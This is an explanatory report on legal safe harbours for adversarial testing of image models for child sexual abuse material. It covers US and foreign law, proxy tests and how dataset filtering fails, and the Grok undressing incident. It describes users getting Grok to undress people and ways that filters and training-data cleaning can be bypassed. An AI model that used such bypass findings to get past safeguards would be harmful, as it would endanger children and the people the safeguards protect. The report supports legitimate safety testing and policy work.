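# Safe harbours for adversarial testing of AI models: what to protect, whom to protect, and how to keep impostors out

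## What is a safe harbour for adversarial testing, and why has one been proposed?

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means trying to make an AI system fail or produce harmful output in order to find and fix its weaknesses. The term "red teaming" comes from computer security, where a red team is a group with permission to imitate an attacker, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects people from legal consequences if they meet stated conditions. It is relevant to adversarial testing because some tests of an AI model can break the law. The clearest case is testing whether an image model will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes AI-generated images where the law treats them as CSAM. Researchers and companies in the United States have been asking for a safe harbour for that test since 2025.

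### When a successful test is a crime

Adversarial testing measures what a model is able to do, rather than what it tends to do when sampled casually. As a harmless example, suppose a company wants an image model that can never draw a blond person wearing glasses, so it keeps every such picture out of the training data. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, built small models along these lines from a public collection of celebrity photographs. The models had seen blond people and people in glasses, but never both at once. With 750 glasses pictures in the training set, about 0.1% of the generated images showed the missing combination; with 1,000, 1.5% did. A company that stopped there might call the model safe enough. In a companion run, with black hair in place of blond, the researchers sampled from the model in a more determined way. The missing combination then appeared more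 than a quarter of the time, although the training set held only 250 glasses pictures. The figures aren't exactly comparable because the hair colours differ, but the gap illustrates how casual sampling can understate what a model is able to do.

This test does no harm when it succeeds, because the tester just looks at a picture of somebody in glasses, tells the engineers and deletes it. If the forbidden picture is CSAM instead, a successful test leaves the tester with an image that US law generally bars anyone from making or keeping.

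In the US, only law enforcement may generate CSAM, according to Kale and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University and at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology. They add that police may lack the budget or technical expertise to assess models. Reporting hotlines may hold CSAM but not generate it. The best known of these is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives US companies' reports of CSAM. AI developers (the companies or people who build or substantially modify models) may not generate it either, although the companies have the engineers and the models.

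The legal risk starts before any picture appears. Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer and policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, explained the problem in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*. Typing the request is technically a request to produce child pornography, the term still on the statute books, and keeping the result is possession of it. So a tester may be in trouble even if the model refuses. (The statutes themselves need a section of their own.)

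The Tech Coalition, an industry body for child safety online, warns in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) that even a test confined to lawful content can unexpectedly produce illegal content, which the company must then report. The group's standard template for reporting AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC covers images from red teaming, so that police don't go looking for a suspect or a victim in the usual sense. The template is sensible, but it doesn't authorise companies to make such images. A company that made one deliberately would, on the face of it, be reporting its own offence.

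A test may not have to create the image at all. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release of July 2026, announced an auditing procedure that checks models for harmful capabilities without generating any output. If methods like this come to work well across many models, the case for immunity gets weaker.

### The proposal

The proposal grew out of a study that Pfefferkorn and a Stanford colleague, Shelby Grossman, published at the end of May 2025 (Techdirt, *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act*, 2025). They interviewed 52 people about AI-generated CSAM. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* lists among the main findings that legal risk is hindering CSAM red teaming at mainstream companies that build AI models. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that employees "don't want to go to prison for doing their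 jobs", and that their employers fear both the law and the publicity.

The study behind that finding also covered schools, police, legislators and victims, and only eight of its 52 participants worked at online platforms, including AI companies. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, also notes that the researchers could not get an interview with any vendor of red-teaming services. Eight people are enough to establish that the fear exists, but not how many companies have cut back their testing or by how much. The finding has some support from outside the study. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that Thorn would do more red teaming if it could, but holds back because nobody there is sure which parts are legally risky.

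In Mithani's article, which Tech Policy Press published on 25 September 2025, Pfefferkorn said the most useful thing the federal government could do was to pass tightly scoped safe harbour legislation, so that technology companies could red team their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. Testers were working "with one hand tied behind their backs", she said, while offenders observed no such limits. The law would have to be federal because a state cannot grant exemptions from federal criminal law. Arkansas already had an exception for adversarial testing, but it did not protect testers from federal charges. Pfefferkorn wanted a short bill and pointed to the REPORT Act of 2024, which made companies preserve their CSAM reports for longer and passed the Senate by unanimous consent. She did not propose statutory wording in the article.

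The idea reached a larger audience after users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, got it to undress people in photographs, including children, around the start of 2026. Pfefferkorn responded in the New York Times on 12 January 2026 with *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*. According to Newser's *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw* (2026), she argued that current law fails to distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and she called on Congress to hold immediate hearings and start work on a safe harbour. A commentator at the blog Pixel Envy, in *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, agreed with her about the law but doubted that xAI had much interest in a safer model. The proposal is limited in this respect, because a safe harbour removes only one reason not to test, and a company that doesn't want to test will still have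 others.

Others have since made similar but not identical requests. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) asks states for a safe harbour covering good-faith detection, reporting, safety research and red teaming, and asks federal policymakers for clear protections for red teaming that involves images. OpenAI would benefit from such a law, so its support is unsurprising. The company also wants states to make clear that an attempt to produce CSAM is a crime even when the model's safeguards block the image. Without an exception, that change would make testing harder, because a test that the safeguards block looks much like a criminal attempt. Kale and colleagues want avenues for "scoped, secure evaluation" by vetted institutions, and they concede that such access would need careful governance to prevent misuse and leaks.

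### What each legal form gives a tester

A safe harbour can take several legal forms, which differ greatly in how much they help the person who needs one. For example, an engineer at an image-model company might run a test that produces an illegal image and then face questions from investigators about the file.

With an exemption, the offence does not apply to certain people or acts. If the engineer fits the clause, there was no crime, and a lawyer can make that point before anybody brings a charge. Investigators may still want evidence that the engineer fits, so even an exemption doesn't guarantee that the engineer will avoid an investigation. The Arkansas exception is of this kind. The US Senate has also passed a related bill, the *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, which would limit the liability of certain companies that store CSAM for law enforcement agencies. Protecting storage for the police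 is much easier to justify than protecting the creation of new images, but the bill suggests that senators will protect private firms that handle this material for a narrow enough purpose.

A defence applies later, as a ground for acquittal that the accused raises after being charged. Depending on the statute, either the accused must prove it or the prosecution must disprove it. A prosecutor who sees an obvious defence will often drop the case, but the engineer can't count on that and may have to go through an arrest and a trial to be found not guilty. This may be enough protection for an employee who fears prison, but not for one who fears being publicly accused of making CSAM.

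The United Kingdom's approach is to offer legal defences to testers whom the Secretary of State has authorised. In a policy paper of November 2025, the UK government proposed a power to make regulations that would create these defences, and that power is now law. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes it as a delegated power to permit relevant organisations to possess CSA image generators (tools for creating child sexual abuse images) for a purpose such as testing what models can do. The power does not itself permit anyone to test, so an engineer without authorisation has no defence under it.

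A non-prosecution policy is a prosecutor's published statement that certain conduct will not lead to charges. In the standard American example, from May 2022, the Department of Justice directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. Legal News (2022) reported that all federal prosecutors must follow the policy and must consult the department's computer crime section before they bring charges under the Act. However, legal experts cited in Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) warned researchers that they could not use the policy as a defence in court, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* adds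 that it has no effect on civil claims. Under a similar policy for CSAM testing, the engineer would have good reason to expect no charge, but could not use the policy as a defence if charged anyway. The department could also withdraw the policy. Pfefferkorn raised a public "comfort letter" of this kind with Mithani as a second-best option.

Last, a company can promise that it will not sue researchers or close their accounts for testing its products in good faith. This does not protect the engineer in this example, whose risk is prosecution by the state, because a company has no power to forgive a crime on the state's behalf.

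### Illegal output and unauthorised access

That company promises appear in this debate at all is a sign that people use "safe harbour" for two separate problems.

One problem is unauthorised access. An outside researcher might try to get past a chatbot's safeguards to find out whether it would help somebody who threatens national security. The answers may be alarming, but they are legal to possess. However, the company's terms of service forbid the attempt, so the company can close the researcher's account or sue, and an anti-hacking law might also apply. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes an open letter of March 2024 in which more than 350 AI researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour against this risk. They pointed out that people who look for flaws in ordinary software could already rely on company promises, established disclosure rules and the Justice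 Department's policy, while people who test AI for safety had nothing comparable.

The other problem is illegal output, where the thing the test produces is unlawful whoever makes it. CSAM is the plain case.

The two problems differ in whether the company's consent helps. Consent removes most of the risk of unauthorised access, because the wrong is doing something to a company's system that the company has not allowed. It has no effect on the risk of illegal output. If a developer tests its own model on its own computers, with its board's written approval, and produces an illegal image, that image is as illegal as if a stranger had made it. Only the state can lift that risk. An academic who wanted to test a company's image model for CSAM would face both problems, and solving one would not solve the other.

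The main subject here is illegal output. Unauthorised access serves as a comparison, chiefly because American security researchers have had a good-faith policy since 2022. According to Newser, Pfefferkorn made the same comparison in her New York Times article, recalling that the Justice Department protected good-faith security researchers only after major hacks by Russian adversaries and warning against another delay of years. The comparison is a persuasive argument against delay, but it needs more care as a guide to what the law should contain. A security researcher who finds a flaw usually ends up with a description of it, while a successful CSAM test produces a file that someone has to secure, report and get rid of.

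### Who should qualify

Most of the dispute is about who may use the protection. Mithani reported a fear, without naming anyone who held it, that offenders would pose as trust-and-safety staff (the people at a technology company who prevent, find and remove abuse of its products) and generate CSAM under cover of the immunity. The law firm Foley & Lardner had raised much the same worry about hackers in *New DOJ CFAA Enforcement Policy Offers Solace*, its note on the 2022 policy. Pfefferkorn suggested extending immunity only to people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. This is a status test, an eligibility rule based on who the tester is. It would give no protection to an academic or a nonprofit without a contract, however good the reasons for the research. OpenAI's blueprint relies on a good-faith test, which is based on the tester's purpose. Kale and colleagues have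 vetted institutions in mind, which is closer to prior authorisation, under which a public authority approves the tester before testing starts.

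## Which laws could a tester break?

A single CSAM test can involve several federal offences, because US law treats asking for, making, keeping and sharing an image as separate acts. Two sections of the U.S. Code matter most. *§ 2252A* makes it a crime to knowingly receive, distribute or possess "child pornography". Section 1466A, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, does the same for obscene pictures of children and also bans producing them. Neither section contains an exception for research or testing.

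A good motive doesn't help much either. Prosecutors must show that the accused acted knowingly, but not that the purpose was sexual or commercial. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, described knowing possession, receipt or distribution of photographic CSAM as effectively a strict liability offence. An engineer who tests whether a model will make such an image, and then looks at the result, has acted knowingly in the ordinary sense of the word.

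### Which AI images are illegal

Section 2256 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions for chapter*, defines child pornography. An image of sexually explicit conduct qualifies if its production involved a real minor. A computer-generated image also qualifies if it is indistinguishable from one of a real minor, meaning that an ordinary viewer would conclude that the minor was real. So does an image created or altered to make an identifiable minor appear to engage in the conduct. The minor must be recognisable as an actual person, by face or by a feature such as a birthmark, but prosecutors need not prove who the minor is.

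Drawings and cartoons can't count as "indistinguishable", but section 1466A covers pictures of any kind if they are obscene, and the child need not exist. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to prurient interest in the view of an average person applying community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A tester's lawyer could argue that a picture produced in a test has scientific value, but the argument looks weak because the jury would be judging the picture, and the value lies in the test.

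Pfefferkorn argued in 2024 that the government may criminalise an AI image if the model's training set included real abuse imagery, even if the child in the image is invented. Testers often can't find out what somebody else's model was trained on, so they may not know whether an image their test produced could be criminalised on this ground.

### What the First Amendment protects

The First Amendment limits how far the government can enforce these statutes. In 1996 Congress banned any computer image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court struck that language down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Its earlier decisions had allowed bans on CSAM because making it abuses a child and circulating it harms the child again. An image made without any child causes neither harm, so the Court held that the First Amendment protects it unless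 it is obscene.

The government had also defended the ban by arguing that offenders could use virtual images to seduce children, that the images would encourage abuse, that they sustained the market for real CSAM, and that they made it harder to prove that a child in a photograph was real. The Court rejected all of these arguments. It did not rule on altered images of identifiable children, because nobody had challenged that part of the law, but it remarked that such images do affect the interests of real children.

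Congress responded in 2003 by replacing "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" and by adding section 1466A. Pfefferkorn found it hard to see a meaningful difference between the old and new wording, and noted in 2024 that no court had yet decided whether the new wording was constitutional. A photorealistic image of an invented child may therefore be illegal under the statute but protected by the Constitution if it isn't obscene. Most sexually explicit images of children probably are obscene, however, so a tester could not rely much on that protection.

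The latest important ruling is *United States v. Anderegg*, which the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued on 25 August 2026. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, used the image model Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children who did not exist, and sent some to a minor. They charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and separately with transferring obscene material to a minor. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and the appeals court agreed. It relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a person merely for having obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to extend that protection to CSAM showing real children, but Anderegg's images showed no real children.

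According to the full opinion, in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the government largely repeated the arguments that failed in 2002, but the court had "some misgivings" about applying the old precedent to current technology. Two of the three judges added that guidance from the Supreme Court would help. They also pointed out, though the government had not, that demand for AI-generated material might increase demand for real abuse images if developers train models on them. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

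The ruling is of almost no use to professional testers, because it concerns possession at home, and a company's servers are not a home. The charges of production and distribution stand. The ruling also does not protect anyone who receives such images. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a federal appeals court upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime pictures of children because the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the child is real or fictional. As a result, within the Seventh Circuit's three states, a private person who keeps an obscene AI image of an invented child at home has a constitutional defence to a possession charge, but an engineer who keeps the same file at work to fix a model probably does not.

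### One test, step by step

Suppose an engineer tests a company's image model over the internet, gets an illegal image, saves it, sends it to a colleague and then has the company report it. The table lists the federal offences that may apply and their prison terms for someone with no relevant prior conviction.

| Step | Offence that may apply | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the request | Attempting to produce an obscene image, or to receive child pornography | 5 to 20 years |
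| The image appears | Producing an obscene image; receiving child pornography | 5 to 20 years |
| Saving the file | Possession, under either statute | Up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the child is prepubescent or under 12 |
| Sending it to a colleague | Distribution by the sender; receipt by the colleague | 5 to 20 years |
| Reporting it | None for making a required report, but the earlier offences remain | None |

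Attempt is the most obvious charge for entering a prompt. Under both statutes, it carries the same range of punishment as the completed offence, including any five-year minimum. Prosecutors already use attempt in AI cases. The first count of the U.S. Department of Justice's 2024 indictment, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, charges both producing an obscene image and attempting to produce one. Section 2252A also punishes anyone who "solicits" material in a way that reflects a belief that it is an obscene depiction of a minor or shows a real minor. Congress presumably had requests between people in mind, and it is less clear that someone can solicit an image from a machine.

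The engineer's liability for the image depends partly on where the model runs. Section 2252A has no general offence of producing child pornography, but it does cover receiving it, and an engineer seems to receive an image when a company's server sends it to their screen. If the model runs on the engineer's own computer, receipt is harder to argue, but producing an obscene image is still an offence under section 1466A.

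Federal law would still cover the test if the computer were disconnected from the internet. Section 1466A applies if the materials used to produce the image have crossed state lines, a condition very few laboratories could avoid meeting. According to a footnote in the full opinion in Anderegg's case, the government planned to prove that his computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet.

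Saving the file adds the offence of possession. Under section 2256, a "visual depiction" includes data on a disk that a computer can turn into a picture, so a folder of unopened outputs can contain child pornography. The engineer might argue that nobody knew which files were illegal, which is reasonable if they were produced by accident but weaker if the test was designed to produce them. Leaving the image on a remote server doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because section 2252A also covers anyone who knowingly accesses child pornography with intent to view it.

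Safety work usually needs more than one person, since the engineer who finds a fault may not be able to fix it. Sending the image to a colleague over the office network may count as distribution, which carries a minimum sentence of five years, and the colleague who asked for it could be charged with receiving it. A team that agrees on the test beforehand also risks a charge of conspiracy, which both statutes cover. If the image shows an identifiable child, the child can also sue for damages under section 2252A, even if prosecutors don't bring charges.

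Congress has provided protection for only one step, reporting. Section 2258A is in the same U.S. Code chapter as section 2252A, *Sexual Exploitation and Other Abuse of Children* (2022), and requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM offences to NCMEC once they know of them. Section 2258B protects providers and their employees from claims and charges that arise from reporting and from preserving what they reported. It does not cover the test that created the image, because the test was neither reporting nor preservation. It also excludes intentional misconduct, and a prosecutor might argue that this includes making the image on purpose. A university laboratory that runs a downloaded model is probably not a provider, in which case it has neither the duty to report nor the protection.

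### Why the existing defences do not fit

The defence that sounds closest to a tester's situation is for people who had fewer than three illegal images. Under both section 2252A and section 1466A, they have a defence to a possession charge if they promptly and in good faith either took reasonable steps to destroy the images or reported them to a law enforcement agency and gave it access to them. This defence suits someone who comes across an illegal image.

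The defence's numerical limit makes it nearly useless for repeated testing. At the 1.5% rate from Kale and colleagues' glasses experiment, a test of 1,000 images would produce about 15 illegal ones, and the defence allows only two. Even at a rate of 0.1%, the same test would have roughly an 8% chance of producing three or more. Measuring a failure rate properly takes a large sample, which makes the tester more likely to lose the defence.

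Keeping the number of images down would not be enough to protect a tester. The defence covers possession, but not production, receipt or distribution, so it does not apply to the charges that carry five-year minimum sentences. It also requires that nobody except law enforcement gets access to the image, so the tester could not show it to the colleague who has to repair the model. The accused must not have retained the image either, but a provider that reports an image has to preserve what it reported, so a company could weaken its employee's defence by meeting its own legal duty.

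Section 2252A contains another defence that looks more promising: the accused can show that nobody used an actual minor to produce the image. This would fit a picture of an invented child, but it is not available for images of identifiable minors, and it is no answer to a charge under section 1466A, where the child's existence is irrelevant. The accused must raise it at least 14 days before trial and describe any expert evidence, so it is something to rely on after an indictment and not a basis for planning a test. There could also be a fight over what "using" a minor means if the model learned from photographs of real children. (A related defence, that everyone in the image was an adult, is meant for real performers.)

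Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that shields online services from much of the liability for what their users post, would not protect a technology company from prosecution under sections 1466A or 2252A. Congress excluded federal criminal law from Section 230 and specifically named the chapters on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children, which contain those two sections. Even without that exclusion, Section 230 would be a poor fit, because it covers material that comes from somebody else, and a company that tests its own model has itself asked for the image.

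### State law and refused prompts

State prosecutors can bring their own charges. By August 2025, 45 states had criminalised AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, according to a count by Enough Abuse, a child-protection organisation. The First Amendment limits these laws too, but their offences and defences vary. Arkansas, for example, has an exception for testing. A company with engineers in one state and servers in another may have to comply with both states' laws. A promise from federal prosecutors would not bind the states, and a federal statute would protect testers from state charges only if Congress chose to override state law.

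Attempts are also likely to become more important in the states. OpenAI's proposal on blocked attempts is easy to justify. An offender who spends an evening trying to get such images from a chatbot has shown what they want, and should not escape because the company built a good filter. Police could also act before the offender finds a model with weaker filters.

But a refused prompt is also the most common result of testing a well-protected model. The federal attempt provisions already apply whether or not the model produces the image, and under a clear state law, testers could no longer hope that a refusal means they committed no offence.

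Much would depend on the tester's intent, because attempt generally requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. A tester who runs a routine check and fully expects the model to refuse can argue that they did not intend to obtain an image. That argument is harder for adversarial testers to make. They would prefer the model to be safe, but their job is to try hard to get the output on each attempt. They differ from an offender in their reason for wanting it, but a jury may never have to consider that reason unless a legislature makes it legally relevant. A legislature that writes a law on blocked attempts should therefore write the exception for testing at the same time.

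### Exposure under German law

The problem also exists outside the United States. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines who could be criminally liable under German law when somebody uses a generative model to make CSAM. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's central cybercrime office and two legal scholars led the legal analysis. Computer scientists supplied the scenarios, which varied factors such as how the developer published the model, its purpose and how well the system moderated its content.

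They concluded that liability depends mainly on intent. The main offender is normally the user who generates the image, but the people responsible for the model may be liable for supporting the offence. These could include an independent developer, a researcher who published a model, or a company's legal representative. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so the company itself cannot be guilty, whereas US prosecutors can charge a company as well as its staff.

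The study is about providers whose users commit crimes, and does not analyse testers. A tester who deliberately generates an image seems closer to the user than to the provider, and so in a worse legal position, although German law makes some allowance for professional duties. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues list content moderation among the factors that may affect a provider's liability. A provider in Germany therefore has a legal reason to make sure that its safeguards work, but the most direct way to check them could expose its staff to a more serious charge.

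### How likely is a prosecution?

The statutes clearly cover the conduct, but that doesn't mean prosecutors are seeking to charge engineers. The reported cases involve very different behaviour. Police learned of Anderegg after Meta reported images that an Instagram user had sent to a minor's account. Seaton's jury also convicted him of possessing child pornography under a separate statute. Neither case reliably indicates how a prosecutor would treat a company employee who had a written test plan and reported to NCMEC.

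Prosecutors have also rarely used section 1466A, the section that best fits images of an invented child. In December 2023 Pfefferkorn found 7,475 court decisions citing section 2252A and only 138 citing section 1466A. She counted decisions rather than prosecutions, and her search predates most AI cases, so the figures are a poor guide to future charges. She suggested that prosecutors might use section 1466A less partly because they must also prove obscenity. If so, they may still use it more as realistic images of invented children become common, because the alternative charge under section 2252A is open to a constitutional challenge.

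A company tester whose work is well documented seems unlikely to be convicted, mostly because a sensible prosecutor would not want the case, but neither statute requires prosecutors to decline it. Even a judge who sympathised with a tester convicted of production or receipt would have to impose at least five years in prison, so a company's lawyers could reasonably advise against a test with even a small chance of that outcome. An independent researcher has more to worry about, with no employer to vouch for the work and perhaps no record of why the images exist apart from the researcher's own notes.

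## What can developers test without immunity, and what do they miss?

A company whose lawyers rule out the direct test can still learn a good deal about its model lawfully. It can check which requests the model refuses, test its written output, test the elements of an illegal image separately, filter the training data, and send some work to organisations that are allowed to handle CSAM. None of these methods directly shows whether the model will make an illegal image.

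### Lawful substitutes

Even a refused request may be a criminal attempt, but a developer can lower the risk by testing the request filter without an image model attached, so that no picture can result. This shows whether the filter catches the requests in the test set, but not what the model would draw if a request got through. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues also point out in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that testers' requests may not resemble what offenders type, and that there is no public benchmark for comparing filters.

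Written output carries less legal risk because the two main federal statutes cover pictures, although obscene writing can break other laws. A developer can therefore test fairly directly whether a chatbot would help someone groom or blackmail a child, but those tests reveal little about image models.

The closest substitute for the direct test is "propensity testing", which Thorn, the child-protection nonprofit, described to the US standards agency NIST in *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*. The tester checks whether the model can make sexual images of adults, including particular people, and whether it can make realistic images of children. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, even if it learned only from adult pornography and innocent pictures of children and never saw CSAM. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) calls this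 compositional generalisation, and the models that drew blond people in glasses are a harmless example of it.

Thorn says only that a model that passes both checks "may" be able to produce CSAM, and the test doesn't measure how often it would. Researchers still don't know when models can combine things they learned separately. This is a problem for websites that host other people's models, which have to judge whether a model can generate CSAM without trying to generate any. Thorn advises them to make this assessment and, if a model can generate CSAM, not to offer it for download until someone has fixed it.

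Checking repairs raises a similar problem. Thorn wants developers to make sure that a request that produced illegal content in one version of a model doesn't do so in the next. The obvious way to check is to repeat the request, which could produce illegal content again.

Still, lawful substitutes spare testers from looking at abuse images, and they would keep that advantage however the law changed. Kale and colleagues warn that exposure to CSAM can cause trauma, and they list the effect of AI-generated material on testers as an open research problem. Even a company with full immunity would therefore have good reason to start with the substitutes.

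### What a child in glasses can show

Developers would have less to test if they could completely remove one of the two ingredients from the training data. Thorn recommends keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. In September 2025 Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that, in a preliminary result, a model could still produce a child wearing glasses after her team had automatically removed about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children.

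Creţu, Kireev, Redmiles and colleagues (2025) reported the full results in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They substituted glasses for the sexual element because glasses raise no ethical problem but, like nudity, can affect how recognisable a person is and whether viewers perceive that person as a child. They compared more than 20 automated methods for detecting children in two collections of captioned images, containing 2.3 million and 34.3 million images. They then trained image models from scratch on each collection, with and without filtering, and asked human raters whether the generated images showed a child in glasses.

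The 94% figure is the best detector's success rate on the smaller collection. On the larger one, the same detector found only about 87% of the children and missed an estimated 519,000 pictures of them. In the test on the smaller collection, it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures that had no child in them.

*Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) measures difficulty by the number of attempts a user needs for a 95% chance of at least one successful image. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. With simple prompts, the filtered models needed 12 attempts when trained on the smaller collection and nine when trained on the larger, which implies that between 22% and 31% of single attempts succeeded. Filtering added about ten attempts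 at most. Because users needed fewer attempts with the larger collection, filtering may offer even less protection in models trained on billions of pictures.

Filtering made the children in the pictures look older, but on average they still looked like minors. Raters judged them to be about 15 on average, compared with seven or eight without filtering.

Creţu and colleagues also looked at what perfect filtering would achieve. They used a Pokémon character created after Stable Diffusion was trained, so the model could not have seen it. No prompt they tried produced the character, but the model could draw it after further training on pictures of it. Perfect filtering may therefore protect a model that a company keeps on its own servers, but not one that people can download and modify. Removing the sexual material has not worked reliably either. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out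 the images that scored highest for sexual content, but researchers later found that the model could still generate explicit pictures.

A proxy like this is better at exposing weak safeguards than at confirming strong ones. If a filter leaves enough behind for a model to draw children in glasses, there is little reason to trust it with worse material. But a model that can't draw a child in glasses isn't necessarily safe, and the figure of 12 attempts can't be assumed to hold for CSAM. The study covered only images with faces, and any bodies in them were clothed, whereas CSAM may not show a face. The researchers acknowledge that they can't confirm whether glasses are a good substitute, because that would require generating CSAM.

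Creţu and colleagues tested models with no other safeguards, but a commercial service usually also screens requests and outputs for sexual images of children. Those screens aren't designed to detect glasses, so the harmless proxy requests pass through them. The proxy can therefore indicate what the model might do if the screens failed, but not how often they fail, which is what a company most needs to know before a launch.

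### Working through partners

Thorn sends some of its work to partners who are allowed to store and review CSAM. An engineer would normally change a model, look at the results and try again. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, the engineers have to wait for a partner's feedback before they can continue. David Rust-Smith, the Thorn engineer, told Mithani that relying on partners limits how fast the team can work. He gave no figures, so it's hard to tell how long a typical wait is.

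The main problem is that even a fast partner could not lawfully prompt an image model to generate new CSAM. It could run a detector over existing images and describe the detector's mistakes. Partners are also scarce. Mithani identifies NCMEC as the only group the federal government has authorised to handle CSAM, and a small developer is unlikely to have Thorn's connections.

### What companies say they do

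Few companies talk publicly about this kind of testing, possibly because they fear the legal consequences. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material and continue to assess what its models can do, but it did not explain how. Meta, Microsoft and Civitai, a site that hosts image models, committed in 2024 to safety principles that include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. OpenAI and Google have made similar pledges, according to Creţu and colleagues. OpenAI has since asked for legal protection for red teaming that involves images, which suggests it sees a gap in what it can now test.

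These commitments are hard to check. Creţu told Koltermann that many companies publicly support the recommendations without revealing which measures they have adopted or how well those measures work. Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that not every developer cleans its training data properly. LAION-5B, a widely used collection of five billion captioned images, contained links to CSAM, and developers trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on data that included some illegal material.

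The most detailed industry advice is the Tech Coalition's guidance of July 2026. It recommends lawful proxies and "adjacent scenarios" where direct testing is impossible, with child-safety and legal experts helping to decide which risks need them. It also advises companies to agree on reporting procedures before testing starts, and to consider testing again whenever a product's features or integrations change materially. It advises against judging a model by its raw number of failures, because 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a far higher failure rate than 500 in ten million. This advice is sensible, but it leaves out the hard part, which is how to choose a proxy and judge how closely it resembles the real thing.

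### Was the Grok failure foreseeable?

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok's account to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The most widely quoted estimate, from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), is that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

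CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from more than 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). About 65% of the sample was sexualised, including 101 images of children, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson's *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). CCDH then scaled these results up to the full set. Because the estimate for children is based on only 101 images, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

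The classification is a bigger source of uncertainty. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini assessed each image for realism, sexual content and the person's age, according to the technology site Red Hot Cyber. A CCDH spokesperson described the sample as "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, so presumably people checked the model's assessments. But people also find it hard to judge age from a picture. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, so some pictures may have been revealing before Grok altered them.

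CCDH's definition of "sexualised" also included people in underwear or swimwear, so the 23,000 images are not all CSAM, although some may be illegal.

Two other counts support the overall scale, though neither tests the estimate for children. Conger and colleagues used AI models to analyse 525,000 of Grok's images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images.

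The Internet Watch Foundation, which classifies CSAM in the UK, did find images that it considered clearly illegal. They showed girls aged between 11 and 13, and someone had allegedly made them with Grok and put them on the dark web. But the foundation had found nothing so clearly illegal from the Grok chatbot on X, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026). Although that was on 8 January, two weeks before CCDH published its estimate, it suggests that most of what alarmed the public was material a company could have tested for lawfully.

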